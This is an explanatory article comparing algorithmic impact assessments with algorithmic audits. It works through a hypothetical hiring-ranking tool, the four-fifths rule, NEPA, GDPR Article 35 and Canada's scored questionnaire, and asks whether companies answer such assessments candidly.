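# Algorithmic impact assessments and algorithmic audits: how they differ and why each may need the other

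## What are algorithmic impact assessments and algorithmic audits?

An algorithmic impact assessment documents a computer system's design choices, the reasons for them and the effects its makers expect it to have on people. The assessment begins before anyone uses the system. An algorithmic audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated criterion or hypothesis and ends in a finding. Both are ways of holding someone to account for software that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment.

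Calls for both increased in the second half of the 2010s. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued for audits in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed impact assessments for public agencies in 2018, and the Canadian government adopted the idea in a directive that took effect in April 2020. In *Examining the Black Box* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and DataKind UK, a charity of volunteer data scientists, found that people used the two terms in different ways and sometimes interchangeably.

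### One hiring tool, examined twice

Suppose a software company builds a tool that scores job applications and ranks them, and an employer interviews the people near the top. A computer can't recognise a "good employee" directly, so the developers have to choose something measurable as a substitute. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021), a law review article on how companies would respond to required impact assessments, gives sales figures, length of stay and performance review scores as examples. The developers pick review scores and train the tool on the employer's records of past staff. They could defend any of the three, but each would put a different mix of people at the top of the list, and performance reviews have a record of bias.

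For an impact assessment, the developers would have to write down these choices and their reasons for them. They would explain why they used review scores and whether they tested alternatives. They would also explain why they chose these training records, whether others were available, and whether those cost too much. If the employer bought the tool off the shelf, it would explain what else it tried and why it rejected the rest. These questions come from Selbst, and a judge or jury would need the answers to decide whether an employer was at fault for failing to use a less discriminatory tool. The finished document might record, for instance, that the developers expect the tool to rank women lower because few women appear among the past staff, and what they plan to do about it. The company then publishes the document or hands it to a regulator.

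An auditor starts with an audit criterion, the specific requirement to compare the evidence against. One possible criterion is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice. The auditor divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool ranks 120 of the men and 60 of the women high enough for an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, and the auditor reports that the tool does not meet the criterion. The auditor needs no opinion on review scores to reach this finding and may never have met the developers.

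In an assessment, developers explain and justify their work, while in an audit, someone compares the system with a criterion. Selbst describes the difference as asking designers for their thinking versus asking whether they completed specific checks. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes auditing in computing as comparing a system with a benchmark and judging whether any deviation is acceptable. The benchmark can be a law, an industry standard, a contract or the developer's own technical description.

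Another auditor with the same data can recompute the 0.67 ratio, but readers can only judge how persuasive the developers' reasons for choosing review scores are. However, the ratio doesn't show whether the review scores, the training records or the pool of applicants produced the gap, which anyone trying to repair the tool would need to know first.

An impact is an effect as an assessment defines and measures it, while a harm is the damage that people suffer. In Moss and colleagues' example of a hiring algorithm, unequal error rates for men and women would be an impact, and unfair exclusion from the job would be the harm. An impact exists only once somebody has decided what to measure, so it may not match the harm. For example, a woman whom the ranking tool wrongly places at the bottom of the list loses the interview whether the impact ratio is 0.67 or 0.95.

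An organisation's own staff carry out an internal, or first-party, audit. Outsiders carry out an external audit, either under contract to the organisation (second-party) or independently of it (third-party).

### Separate origins

Impact assessments come from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 introduced the environmental impact statement, which sets out the choices behind a project and the reasons for them. The act covers any project that needs federal money or a federal permit, so private firms have written these statements for as long as public agencies have. One statement may cover chemical pollution, traffic, lost habitat and damage to archaeological remains. Specialists in privacy, human rights and data protection adopted the form before anyone applied it to algorithms. As the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK point out, an environmental impact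 assessment is about effects *on* the environment, while an algorithmic impact assessment is about the effects *of* algorithms.

Algorithmic audits come from two sources that have little in common. One is the field experiment on discrimination, in which social scientists send employers job applications that are identical except for the name, then compare the replies by the gender or ethnicity the name suggests. In other experiments, they send matched pairs of testers to the same landlord. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) traces algorithm audits to these experiments through a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. A researcher could test the ranking tool in the same way, by submitting one CV under two names and comparing their rankings.

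The other source is the financial audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a review of a business's statements, reports and records to verify that they match the activities they represent. A financial auditor tries to check everything that matters, whereas a field experimenter tests one hypothesis and can ignore everything else about the employer. Someone who calls for "algorithm audits" may have either model in mind, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK attribute much of the confusion about the term to this ambiguity.

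### The four-way scheme of 2020

To clarify the terms, the two organisations reviewed the literature, talked to experts from several disciplines and split each in two. They use "deployment" to mean putting a system into use.

| Approach | Who | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit (a kind of audit) | Researchers, investigative journalists, data scientists | After deployment | A narrow test of a system for bias |
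| Regulatory inspection (a kind of audit) | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | After deployment, potentially ongoing | A broad check of whether a system complies with regulation or norms |
| Algorithmic risk assessment (a kind of impact assessment) | Those who create or commission the system | Before deployment, potentially ongoing | A study of the system's possible effects on society |
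| Algorithmic impact evaluation (a kind of impact assessment) | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | A study of the system's effects on its users or on the population it touches |

All four methods could be applied to the same ranking tool. A journalist who submits paired CVs is doing a bias audit. An equality regulator who demands the training data and interviews the developers is carrying out a regulatory inspection. Developers who give their own account of their choices are producing a risk assessment, and an economist who compares the people hired before and after the employer introduced the tool is doing an impact evaluation.

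Most of the rows had real examples. In the bias audit *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three companies' face-analysis services and found that the services misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. The scheme's example of an impact evaluation is a 2018 study by Stanford researchers, who compared outcomes before and after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse. Accuracy improved moderately among the reports that staff chose to investigate and fell slightly among those they set aside.

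The scheme is an early one, and its creators acknowledged that they knew of few regulatory inspections of algorithms in practice and of no published case study of the Canadian assessment in use. Some of its distinctions have also not held up. It places audits after deployment, but in *AI auditing*, a survey that includes 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) also recognise audits before deployment and during redesign. Selbst's definition of an impact assessment requires the work to start before the system is deployed, which would exclude the scheme's bottom row.

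Even the scheme's example of a regulatory inspection combines auditing with impact assessment. The example is the draft AI auditing framework of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Selbst notes that the draft includes an instruction for organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment for all automated processing.

### The dispute over the terms

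Researchers disagree about this loose usage. In *Assessing the Assessment*, Sloane and Moss (2023) observe that others mention audits and impact assessments together and sometimes treat them as two sides of one coin. They think this is a mistake and argue that the two differ in ways that matter a great deal for managing a system's effects, produce different forms of accountability, and complement each other.

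Selbst doubts that anyone can draw the line so firmly. Some people use "audit" to mean checking off a list of best practices, others a test of inputs against outputs, as in fair-housing investigations, and others the prolonged back-and-forth in which financial regulators monitor a firm. Selbst therefore names the features that make an impact assessment useful instead of adding another definition for people to contest. A useful assessment starts early, relies on open-ended questions, and produces documents that people outside the project can access. Selbst groups any audit that works in substantially the same way with impact assessments, whatever its label.

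Two examples support Selbst's point about the labels. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents an "audit method" for AI projects that relies mainly on open interview questions, most of them the same for every project. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, in the 2020 version that Selbst examined, consisted of about 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, with points for the answers. That is close to a top-down checklist, a fixed list that someone other than the developer writes and applies in the same way to every system. A reader can therefore learn rather little about what a procedure involved from its name alone.

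Yet Selbst's own criticism of the Canadian form depends on the distinction between explaining and checking. Selbst objects that the form asks designers to choose from fixed answers when it should ask them to explain themselves, which would be an odd objection if explaining and checking were the same. The disagreement with Sloane and Moss is therefore smaller than it looks. The names overlap much more than the activities do, although one procedure can include both activities.

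Other writers divide the field differently. Kim and colleagues separate audit from "assurance", a term borrowed from accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find fault, while assurance also covers the process of building the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They place impact assessments in a third group, among the tools that organisations use mainly on themselves. They acknowledge that earlier authors called much of this "auditing". Mökander's review of the literature on AI auditing keeps that single term but distinguishes process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the system itself.

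The closest thing to a shared definition comes from Birhane and colleagues, who call the practice of AI auditing "muddled and imprecise". They define an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that compares the target with articulated expectations for the purpose of accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA mixtures, adopts this definition. The definition is broad because "independent" requires only that the auditors be separate from the team that built the system, so they can work for the same organization.

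The meanings of "internal" and "external" also vary between papers. If the employer hires a consultancy to examine the ranking tool, the consultancy is a second party and its audit is external under the three-party scheme of Moss and colleagues. Birhane and colleagues would call the same consultancy an internal auditor because it is under contract to the employer. Kim and colleagues would call it a third party because it is outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

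The confusion has consequences once legislators write "audit" into statutes. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu warn that a law calling for an "audit" can mean either a firm's assessment of itself, a category in which they include algorithmic impact assessments, or a thorough examination by independent people with access to the data. In their view, an assessment measures a firm against its own goals and is less rigorous than an audit, which measures it against a third party's standards.

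Their evidence for the ranking comes from privacy settlements in which the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, requires companies to obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Such an assessment differs from developers explaining their design choices, and is weak evidence of how candid those explanations would be.

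The warning about wording is harder to dismiss. If a city requires an "audit" of hiring software without defining the word, the maker of the ranking tool could comply by writing a statement of its good intentions or by paying an outsider to compute the impact ratio. An applicant who heard only that the tool had passed an audit could not tell which the maker had done.

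## How does an impact assessment ask developers to explain their decisions?

An impact assessment requires more from the maker of the ranking tool than a statement of good intentions, because someone else chooses the questions, sets the deadline and reads the answers. Three models exist in law: the American environmental impact statement, the European data protection impact assessment and Canada's scored questionnaire. They differ in how fully developers must explain their decisions, and to whom.

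### Early thinking and a lasting record

In the published version of the article (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, volume 35, 2021), Selbst gives impact assessments two aims. One is to make developers think about a system's effects on society before anyone uses it, while it is still easy to change. In the first month of the project, the developers of the ranking tool can easily replace review scores with another measure of a good employee. Once the employer has connected the tool to its recruitment software and trained its staff to read the rankings, the developers would have to start again to make the same change. An assessment that comes after the damage can't serve this aim. Facebook, for example, agreed to a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar only after people had used the platform to incite genocide there.

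The other aim is to leave a record. A court or regulator can use it to hold the developers to account, and policymakers can use it to learn how companies build such systems before writing stricter rules. Outsiders know that a hiring tool can discriminate, but they don't know which design choices make it do so, because companies build almost all AI systems in private, even the ones that public agencies use.

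An assessment gets developers to think early only if they take it seriously, and Selbst expects that only from organisations that feel an obligation to society. The record is useful even when a company is merely complying, because a regulator can learn something from an incomplete account. Selbst doesn't claim that assessments are the best form of regulation. Some technologies, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately, and if reformers get only one chance to legislate, using it for assessments could be a mistake. But without assessments, legislators would be writing rules for systems they know little about.

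### The environmental statement and AI Now's adaptation

Before the National Environmental Policy Act, US federal agencies did not routinely consider a project's effects on the environment or explore alternatives to it. An environmental impact statement must evaluate the reasonable alternatives, including those the agency rejects. In the form that Selbst takes as a model, the agency publishes a draft, the public comments on it, and the agency must respond to their comments in the final statement. Federal regulations set a limit of 300 pages for exceptional cases, which some agencies exceeded, and critics often complain that the statements contain more information than anyone can use.

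The act does not require an agency to pick the least harmful option, but considering alternatives has changed agencies' decisions in many instances, according to *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, an entry in a policy tracker from Harvard's environmental law programme. The procedure influences decisions because agencies must write down their reasons and show them to people who may object.

The AI Now Institute adapted this model for algorithms. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that a public agency complete four steps before it commits itself to a system:

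1. Publish its definition of an "automated decision system", so that the public can judge whether the definition leaves out systems that matter.
2. Disclose each existing or planned system, with its purpose, its reach, the rules for using it and the timetable.
3. Assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects, and set out how the agency will deal with any problems.
4. Propose a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

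The public then comments. Anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly can go to an oversight body or court. The agency repeats the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. The rules apply however the agency acquires the system, because ordinary purchasing checks miss some systems. For example, the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the platform less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

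Outside comments matter because the people who write an assessment can overlook an effect. Reisman and colleagues cite a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas. The people who wrote its environmental assessment had not anticipated that construction would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, whose residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement from the Federal Highway Administration.

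When an agency buys a system, it usually can't explain the design choices because only the seller knows the reasons for them. Reisman and colleagues would therefore have agencies require sellers to waive trade secrecy over information about testing and unequal effects. But their four steps do not include a list of rejected alternatives, which is one of the most useful parts of the environmental statement. An agency following them could describe the ranking tool in detail without saying what else it might have bought.

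### The environmental model since 2025

The American model that AI Now borrowed from has since lost its common regulations. The White House Council on Environmental Quality issued guidelines for environmental impact statements in 1970, and President Carter ordered it to issue regulations in 1977, as the council recounts in the Federal Register (2026). The council withdrew all those regulations in an interim rule in February 2025 and finalized the withdrawal on 8 January 2026. The act itself still applies, according to the construction trade report *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (ENR, 2026), and each agency now has to set its own procedure.

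Seven agencies published new procedures under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in July 2025. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that, in general, more projects are exempt from review, the public has fewer opportunities to comment, and agencies may choose whether to publish draft statements. Several agencies replaced binding regulations with non-binding guidance. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of the Interior rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative effects.

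Congress may go further. On 9 November 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to proceed towards debate on a bill that would shorten reviews and narrow access to the courts (Jones 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). The bill was not law as of 15 November. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder 2026), a memo opposing the bill, argues that the bill's court provisions would make whatever is left of the environmental act unenforceable. Supporters answer that long reviews delay energy and infrastructure projects.

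Much of the model depended on regulations. The public draft, which gave outsiders something to comment on, became optional without any change to the statute. A legislature that wants public drafts of algorithmic impact assessments would be wise to require them by statute. None of this shows whether open questions produce useful answers.

### Article 35 of the GDPR

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires public and private organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Official guidance interprets "high risk" broadly, and some scholars Selbst cites conclude that almost every machine learning system would need an assessment. Others add that showing why a system doesn't need an assessment will often require one.

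The organisation has to describe the processing systematically, justify it and set out the measures it plans against the risks. An employer with the ranking tool would explain which details it takes from applicants' CVs, why it needs software to rank people, and how it will protect them from unfair rankings. It has no explicit duty to describe the options it rejected, though Selbst thinks the duty to set out protective measures may lead it to describe some of them anyway. An employer that promises to check selection rates every month will probably have to say what it's worried about, but it could still leave out that the developers considered and rejected sales figures.

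The European assessment differs from the environmental statement most in who reads it. The law does not require organisations to publish even a summary, though official guidance recommends it. Instead, an organisation that finds a high risk must consult its data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues criticise the European model for this, because it gives outside researchers and the people affected no built-in way to challenge the assessment.

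Selbst is more sympathetic to confidentiality for private companies. Publication can expose trade secrets, and a company that expects competitors to read its answers has a reason to keep them vague. A regulator could read the full answers in confidence and still publish the general lessons, but it might grow too close to the companies, and nobody outside would be able to notice.

Scholars also disagree about whether a data protection assessment covers enough. According to Selbst, Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue that Article 35, combined with the GDPR's other rights and duties, already effectively requires algorithmic impact assessments. Alessandro Mantelero argues that Article 35 does not adequately address ethical and social issues.

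### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they start using an automated decision system. Private employers don't have to, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes AI tools that screen CVs for interviews, so a department that bought the ranking tool would have to complete it.

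The first version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. The current version has 65 about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, then again before the system goes live to check that its answers match what the developers built. It then publishes the final results.

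Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. Questions about data can contribute 55 of these and questions about effects on people and the environment 52. Answers about protective measures add up to a separate mitigation score of at most 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

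| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Official description |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little to no impact |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate impact |
| III | 51% to 75% | High impact |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high impact |

Suppose the ranking tool gets a raw score of 48. That is 28% of 169, which puts it at Level II. If the department earns 62 or more mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 40.8, or 24%, and the tool drops to Level I. Higher levels bring more duties. In its guidance on peer review, the Government of Canada (2025) requires a department to consult at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, so at Level I the department would not have to consult any.

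A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about protective measures, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But the rule fits poorly with the assessment's purpose when the question is about risks, since a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower risk score than one that has looked into it.

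### One dataset, two kinds of question

To show what Canada's fixed answers leave out, Selbst applies several of the form's questions about data to a discriminatory hiring algorithm. The questions come from the 2020 version and remain, with small changes to the options, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The developers of the ranking tool might answer four of them like this:

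| Closed question | Plausible answer | What a regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system use personal information as input data? | Yes | The tool reads CVs, as any hiring tool would |
| Who controls the data? | Private sector | A company has the records, on unknown terms |
| Will the system use data from multiple different sources? | No | There is one source, but not whether there were others or what they cost |
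| Who collected the data used for training the system? | A non-government third party | The developers got the records from somebody else, for reasons unknown |

All four answers are true, but a regulator who read them still could not tell whether the tool is likely to discriminate. Using a single source might have made the rankings more biased, or it might have been the only option.

Selbst's alternative is a single open question. It asks developers to describe all their training data, where the data came from, who controls them, why the developers chose them and what effects they expect from the choice. A candid answer might read:

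> We used the employer's records of 2,400 people it hired between 2014 and 2024, with their CVs and performance review scores. The employer controls the records. We looked at a larger set of CVs from a data broker, but it had no review scores and the licence cost more than the rest of the project. About a fifth of the staff had missed at least one review. We entered the lowest score for each missing review, because leaving those people out would have given us too few records. Only 22% of the staff are women, so we expect the tool to rank women lower. We will compare selection rates every month.

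Now the regulator knows why there was only one source and can ask whether the developers really couldn't afford the broker's price. The developers have also put in writing that they expected women to rank lower, which could matter in court. If ten other companies give the same account of what brokers charge, the regulator learns something about the whole industry and might conclude that a shared dataset would do more good than another penalty.

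The open question also works across different fields. Personal data raise different concerns in hiring, lending and medicine, so a questionnaire would need a separate version for each to cover them all properly. A lender could answer the same open question as developers in other fields by describing its own data.

Canada's form is more open-ended than it was when Selbst wrote. In 2020 it already had a few boxes for written answers, but these didn't count toward the score. The 2025 version also requires departments to explain why they chose their model, why they excluded any data, and how they checked that the training data represent the people the system serves. It still doesn't require them to explain why they chose one set of training data over another.

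A completed form shows how the two kinds of answer work together. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the Canadian scheme, filled one in for its own trial of Knockri, software that scores recorded job interviews. The form, titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, appeared on the *Open Government Portal* in February 2024. Its ticked boxes show that a third party collected the training data, which adds four points, and that the system doesn't use multiple sources, which adds none.

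In its written answers, the Secretariat explains that interviewing 400 candidates in person would take over 400 hours. It considered VidCruiter, a rival product, but rejected it because it records interviews without scoring them. The Secretariat also explains that Knockri's developers did not train the software on human interviewers' ratings, to keep those interviewers' biases out.

Written answers can also give readers reason to doubt a ticked one. The Secretariat answered "No" when asked whether the system would use personal information as input data, which scored zero points. Elsewhere in the same form, it described the input as audio recordings of candidates' interview answers and listed those recordings among the personal information that Knockri would collect and keep.

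### Problems that nobody thought to ask about

Suppose that, two years after the ranking tool goes into use, applicants with long career breaks complain that it always puts them near the bottom. An investigator confirms the pattern but can't see the cause. The four ticked boxes don't help, because the questionnaire's writers hadn't considered career breaks.

The developers' written answer gives the investigator a lead, although they were not thinking about career breaks either. Staff who go on parental or sick leave miss performance reviews, and the developers gave every missing review the lowest score. People who have taken long leave before may be more likely to take it again, so the tool could have learned to treat a gap in a CV as a sign of poor work. The investigator can test this by asking the developers to retrain the tool without those scores and checking whether the applicants move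 up.

Selbst's main argument for open questions is that developers' explanations help investigators find out what caused a bad result. The choices that go into a complex system interact, so its outputs alone rarely reveal which of them was responsible. Investigators have to compare what the developers did with what they could have done, which requires knowing what alternatives they had and why they rejected them. Recorded reasons also let investigators look into problems nobody thought to ask about at the time, whereas a closed question requires its author to know about the problem in advance.

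An investigator could find the rule about missing reviews in the training code, but would still need the developers' explanation for it. The code wouldn't show that they had considered leaving out people with missing reviews, or that they decided against it because they had too few records. Without the reason, the investigator can't tell whether the choice was careless or defensible, and the people who made it may have left the company.

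The argument depends on the developers mentioning the missing reviews. They could have written that they used "high-quality historical data relevant to the role", which would have been as little help as the ticked boxes. Companies often have good reasons to prefer statements like that.

### The case for closed questions

Closed questions take little time to answer. The previous version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which had around 80 questions, gave a minimum completion time of 35 minutes. The current version must take longer, as it has more questions and asks for more written explanations, but it is still much less work than an environmental statement. Closed questions also save reviewers time. A regulator can sort a thousand completed questionnaires by score in seconds, but its staff would need months to read a thousand candid essays.

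Fixed questions also make answers comparable. Reisman and colleagues describe how University of Maryland students asked authorities in all fifty US states for records on the algorithms they use to predict reoffending. The replies varied so much that it was hard to compare one state with another. Reisman and colleagues therefore propose that agencies should ideally settle in advance which issues and harms every self-assessment will cover. But the comparison also depends on how points are assigned. The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Two systems with very different risks can therefore reach the same total.

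Yes-or-no questions are also easier to enforce. If developers used two sources but answer "no" to the question about multiple sources, a regulator can prove the answer is false. Proving that an explanation is inadequate requires first deciding how detailed it should have been. Canada's points also directly determine a department's duties, so no official has to judge whether the department's reasoning is good enough before requiring it to consult an expert.

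A closed question can also remind developers of a problem they would not have raised themselves. Selbst accepts that Canada's form may encourage early thinking, because departments see the questions before they design the system. One question in the 2025 version is whether the department has checked, or will check, for variables that could be proxies, meaning stand-ins for protected characteristics such as sex or disability. A gap in a CV can be a proxy for both, so this question might have helped the developers of the ranking tool catch the problem with career breaks before launch. The version the Secretariat completed for Knockri had no such question.

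## Do developers give candid answers?

The investigator in the career-break example got a lead only because the developers had mentioned the missing reviews, and they could easily have kept quiet about them. The main objection to bottom-up documentation, in which developers explain their choices in their own words, is that they can omit such details. They have a reason to do so, because the company that knows most about a system also has the most to lose by disclosing what it knows.

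Suppose the company's lawyer edits the developers' candid answer before a regulator sees it. The lawyer changes "Only 22% of the staff are women, so we expect the tool to rank women lower" to "We monitor results across demographic groups", and replaces the sentence about giving missing reviews the lowest score with "We treated incomplete records consistently". The lawyer also deletes the data broker's price as commercially sensitive. The edited answer is still true, but the investigator would have nothing in it to follow up.

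### Why a company would write less than it knows

Selbst supports open questions but expects companies to weaken assessments in much this way, partly to avoid liability. In Selbst's reading, an applicant whom the ranking tool disadvantages will probably lose a US discrimination case unless the employer was at fault for not using a less discriminatory version. An assessment that lists the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them gives the applicant much of the evidence of that fault.

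The developers may therefore be safer if they never test the alternatives, because they would then have no results to record. If they tried sales figures, found that women ranked higher and kept review scores anyway, the assessment would prove that they knew about the difference. Selbst notes that no regulation currently gives a company a reason to run such tests or record the results.

A legislature could create a safe harbour, which would protect companies from being sued over what they admit. Selbst warns that safe harbours can grant too much immunity too easily. Without one, however, companies are likely to be less candid the more useful their records would be in court.

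Developers who write things down also risk bad publicity. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes an assessment of San José's trial of computer vision, software that interprets images. A front-page newspaper article broke the news of the trial while the assessment was still under way. An organisation that expects such coverage has a reason to write every answer as if a journalist will read it.

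The profit motive discourages candour even when nobody fears a lawsuit. Testing sales figures might delay the ranking tool by a month, and few customers would pay more for the result. Selbst cites research by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who found that investors pressed ethics staff at technology companies to adopt only practices that did not hurt profits. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, found that companies take data security more seriously than customers' privacy because security has a clearer effect on profits.

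A further reason is legal managerialism, in which a company's lawyers and managers reinterpret a legal duty in terms of the company's priorities and turn it into an internal procedure that looks like compliance. Selbst takes much of this account from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was ambiguous, so employers decided for themselves what it required. They set up human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. Many of these measures did little to reduce discrimination, but judges came to treat their existence as evidence that an employer was obeying the law.

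The same could happen to a law that requires companies to "assess the effects" of hiring software. The maker of the ranking tool appoints a manager for responsible AI, who buys a template and fills in similar paragraphs for every product. Years later, a court asks whether the company had an assessment process and finds that it did. The company exists to build and sell software, so it handles the new duty like other paperwork, even if nobody there is lying or cynical.

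Impact assessments are especially vulnerable to this. A law meant to elicit explanations must leave developers some freedom in how they answer, and managers can use that freedom to reinterpret the duty. American courts have also tended to treat impact assessments as procedure. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the National Environmental Policy Act was "essentially procedural", although Congress had written ambitious environmental goals into it.

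Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who study corporate privacy, argue that managerialism can benefit the public, because companies take privacy more seriously once managers treat it as an ordinary business risk. This seems plausible for harms that could become scandals, but it is less reassuring for applicants with career breaks, since a company risks little by ignoring a pattern that nobody outside can see.

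Selbst's remedy is for the law to set some concrete minimum outcomes, including which harms an assessment must cover, and leave the rest open. A company can only reinterpret a duty that is ambiguous. Selbst acknowledges that companies may then aim for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent.

### Is a partial record enough?

Selbst also argues that policymakers can learn from assessments even if many companies evade them. If thirty out of a hundred companies that make hiring tools described their training data candidly, the regulator would learn what data brokers charge and how developers deal with missing reviews. Companies run into similar problems and try similar solutions, so each further candid answer would tend to add less. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) points to the same kind of overlap in a report on Dutch pilots of a fundamental-rights assessment. It recommends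 that public bodies coordinate their assessments better, especially when municipalities use the same algorithms.

The argument works if the thirty candid companies resemble the other seventy, but they may not, because companies with good results have less to hide. If all thirty handled missing reviews carefully and most of the seventy treated a missing review as the lowest score, the regulator would conclude that the industry was more careful than it is. More answers from careful companies would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

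A skewed record can still be useful. From the thirty answers, the regulator would learn that missing reviews are a problem, and it could then ask the other seventy about them directly. But a partial record does little for an applicant rejected by one of those seventy. Selbst accepts this because an assessment is not meant to vindicate a particular person's rights.

Selbst hopes that the evasive companies will eventually follow the candid ones. Sociologists call the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike "institutional isomorphism". Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who popularised the idea, described three causes: pressure from outside forces such as the law, imitation of peers, and professionals with the same training who bring the same norms to each employer. Some companies also do more than the law requires. For example, pulp mills have spent heavily on reducing smells,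 and Apple made apps ask iPhone users for permission to track them. If a leading maker of hiring software published candid assessments and gained a better reputation, others might copy it.

The research Selbst cites offers only modest support for this hope. Dorothy Thornton, Robert Kagan and Neil Gunningham studied the US trucking industry and found that social pressure does little in a highly competitive industry without regulation, though companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go beyond the law. A small maker of hiring tools has little public reputation to protect, because most applicants never learn who made the software that ranked them.

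Copying can also spread evasion. Edelman and Waldman both seem to think copying lowers standards, and Waldman watched privacy professionals share their protocols at industry conferences. A set of safe phrases is much easier to copy than an honest account of one's own data. Selbst admits that it is hard to tell how commonly companies exceed their legal duties. Selbst also warns about relying on leaders, alluding to Google, which lost the leaders of its AI ethics team within three months.

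### Canada's record in practice

Most of the evidence on completed assessments comes from governments, because companies rarely publish theirs. Public agencies have no shareholders, so they largely lack a profit motive, but they can still fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Selbst notes that they too reinterpret policies to suit their main mission.

Canadian departments were slow to publish the assessments that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires. The government introduced the directive in 2019, but in February 2021 the *Globe and Mail* reported that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also revealed that the Department of National Defence had not done a required assessment, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in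 government*.

The total has grown slowly since. Researchers writing in The Conversation in 2024 counted 18 published assessments (*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*). By August of that year there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Departments have published more since then, including an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition in the passport programme, available on the Government of Canada's open data portal.

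These figures don't show how often departments skip a required assessment, because that would take a count of the systems that needed one. The closest thing to such a count is Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. Because the register includes early projects and tools that make no decisions about anyone, it doesn't show that departments skipped nearly 400 assessments. Leaving out the 86% of systems that departments use internally wouldn't give the right count either, since internal software that helps an official decide a case may still need an assessment.

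The government itself had to compile the register from several sources. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, these included impact assessments, access to information requests, answers to questions in Parliament and other existing records.

### What the answers leave out

Officials who run the Canadian scheme told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them with technical staff. IT departments often handled the early ones, and their staff may not have known enough about human rights or social effects. The officials saw improvement at the immigration department, which nearly half of the published assessments concern. They were judging their own scheme, but their account suggests that a poor answer may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of candor.

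In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) fault the questions developers are asked. They examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The form began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. It asked for only the general type of training data. Under protective measures, it asked whether a documented process existed for handling unexpected effects, but not which design choices might cause them. They conclude that the form may work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp".

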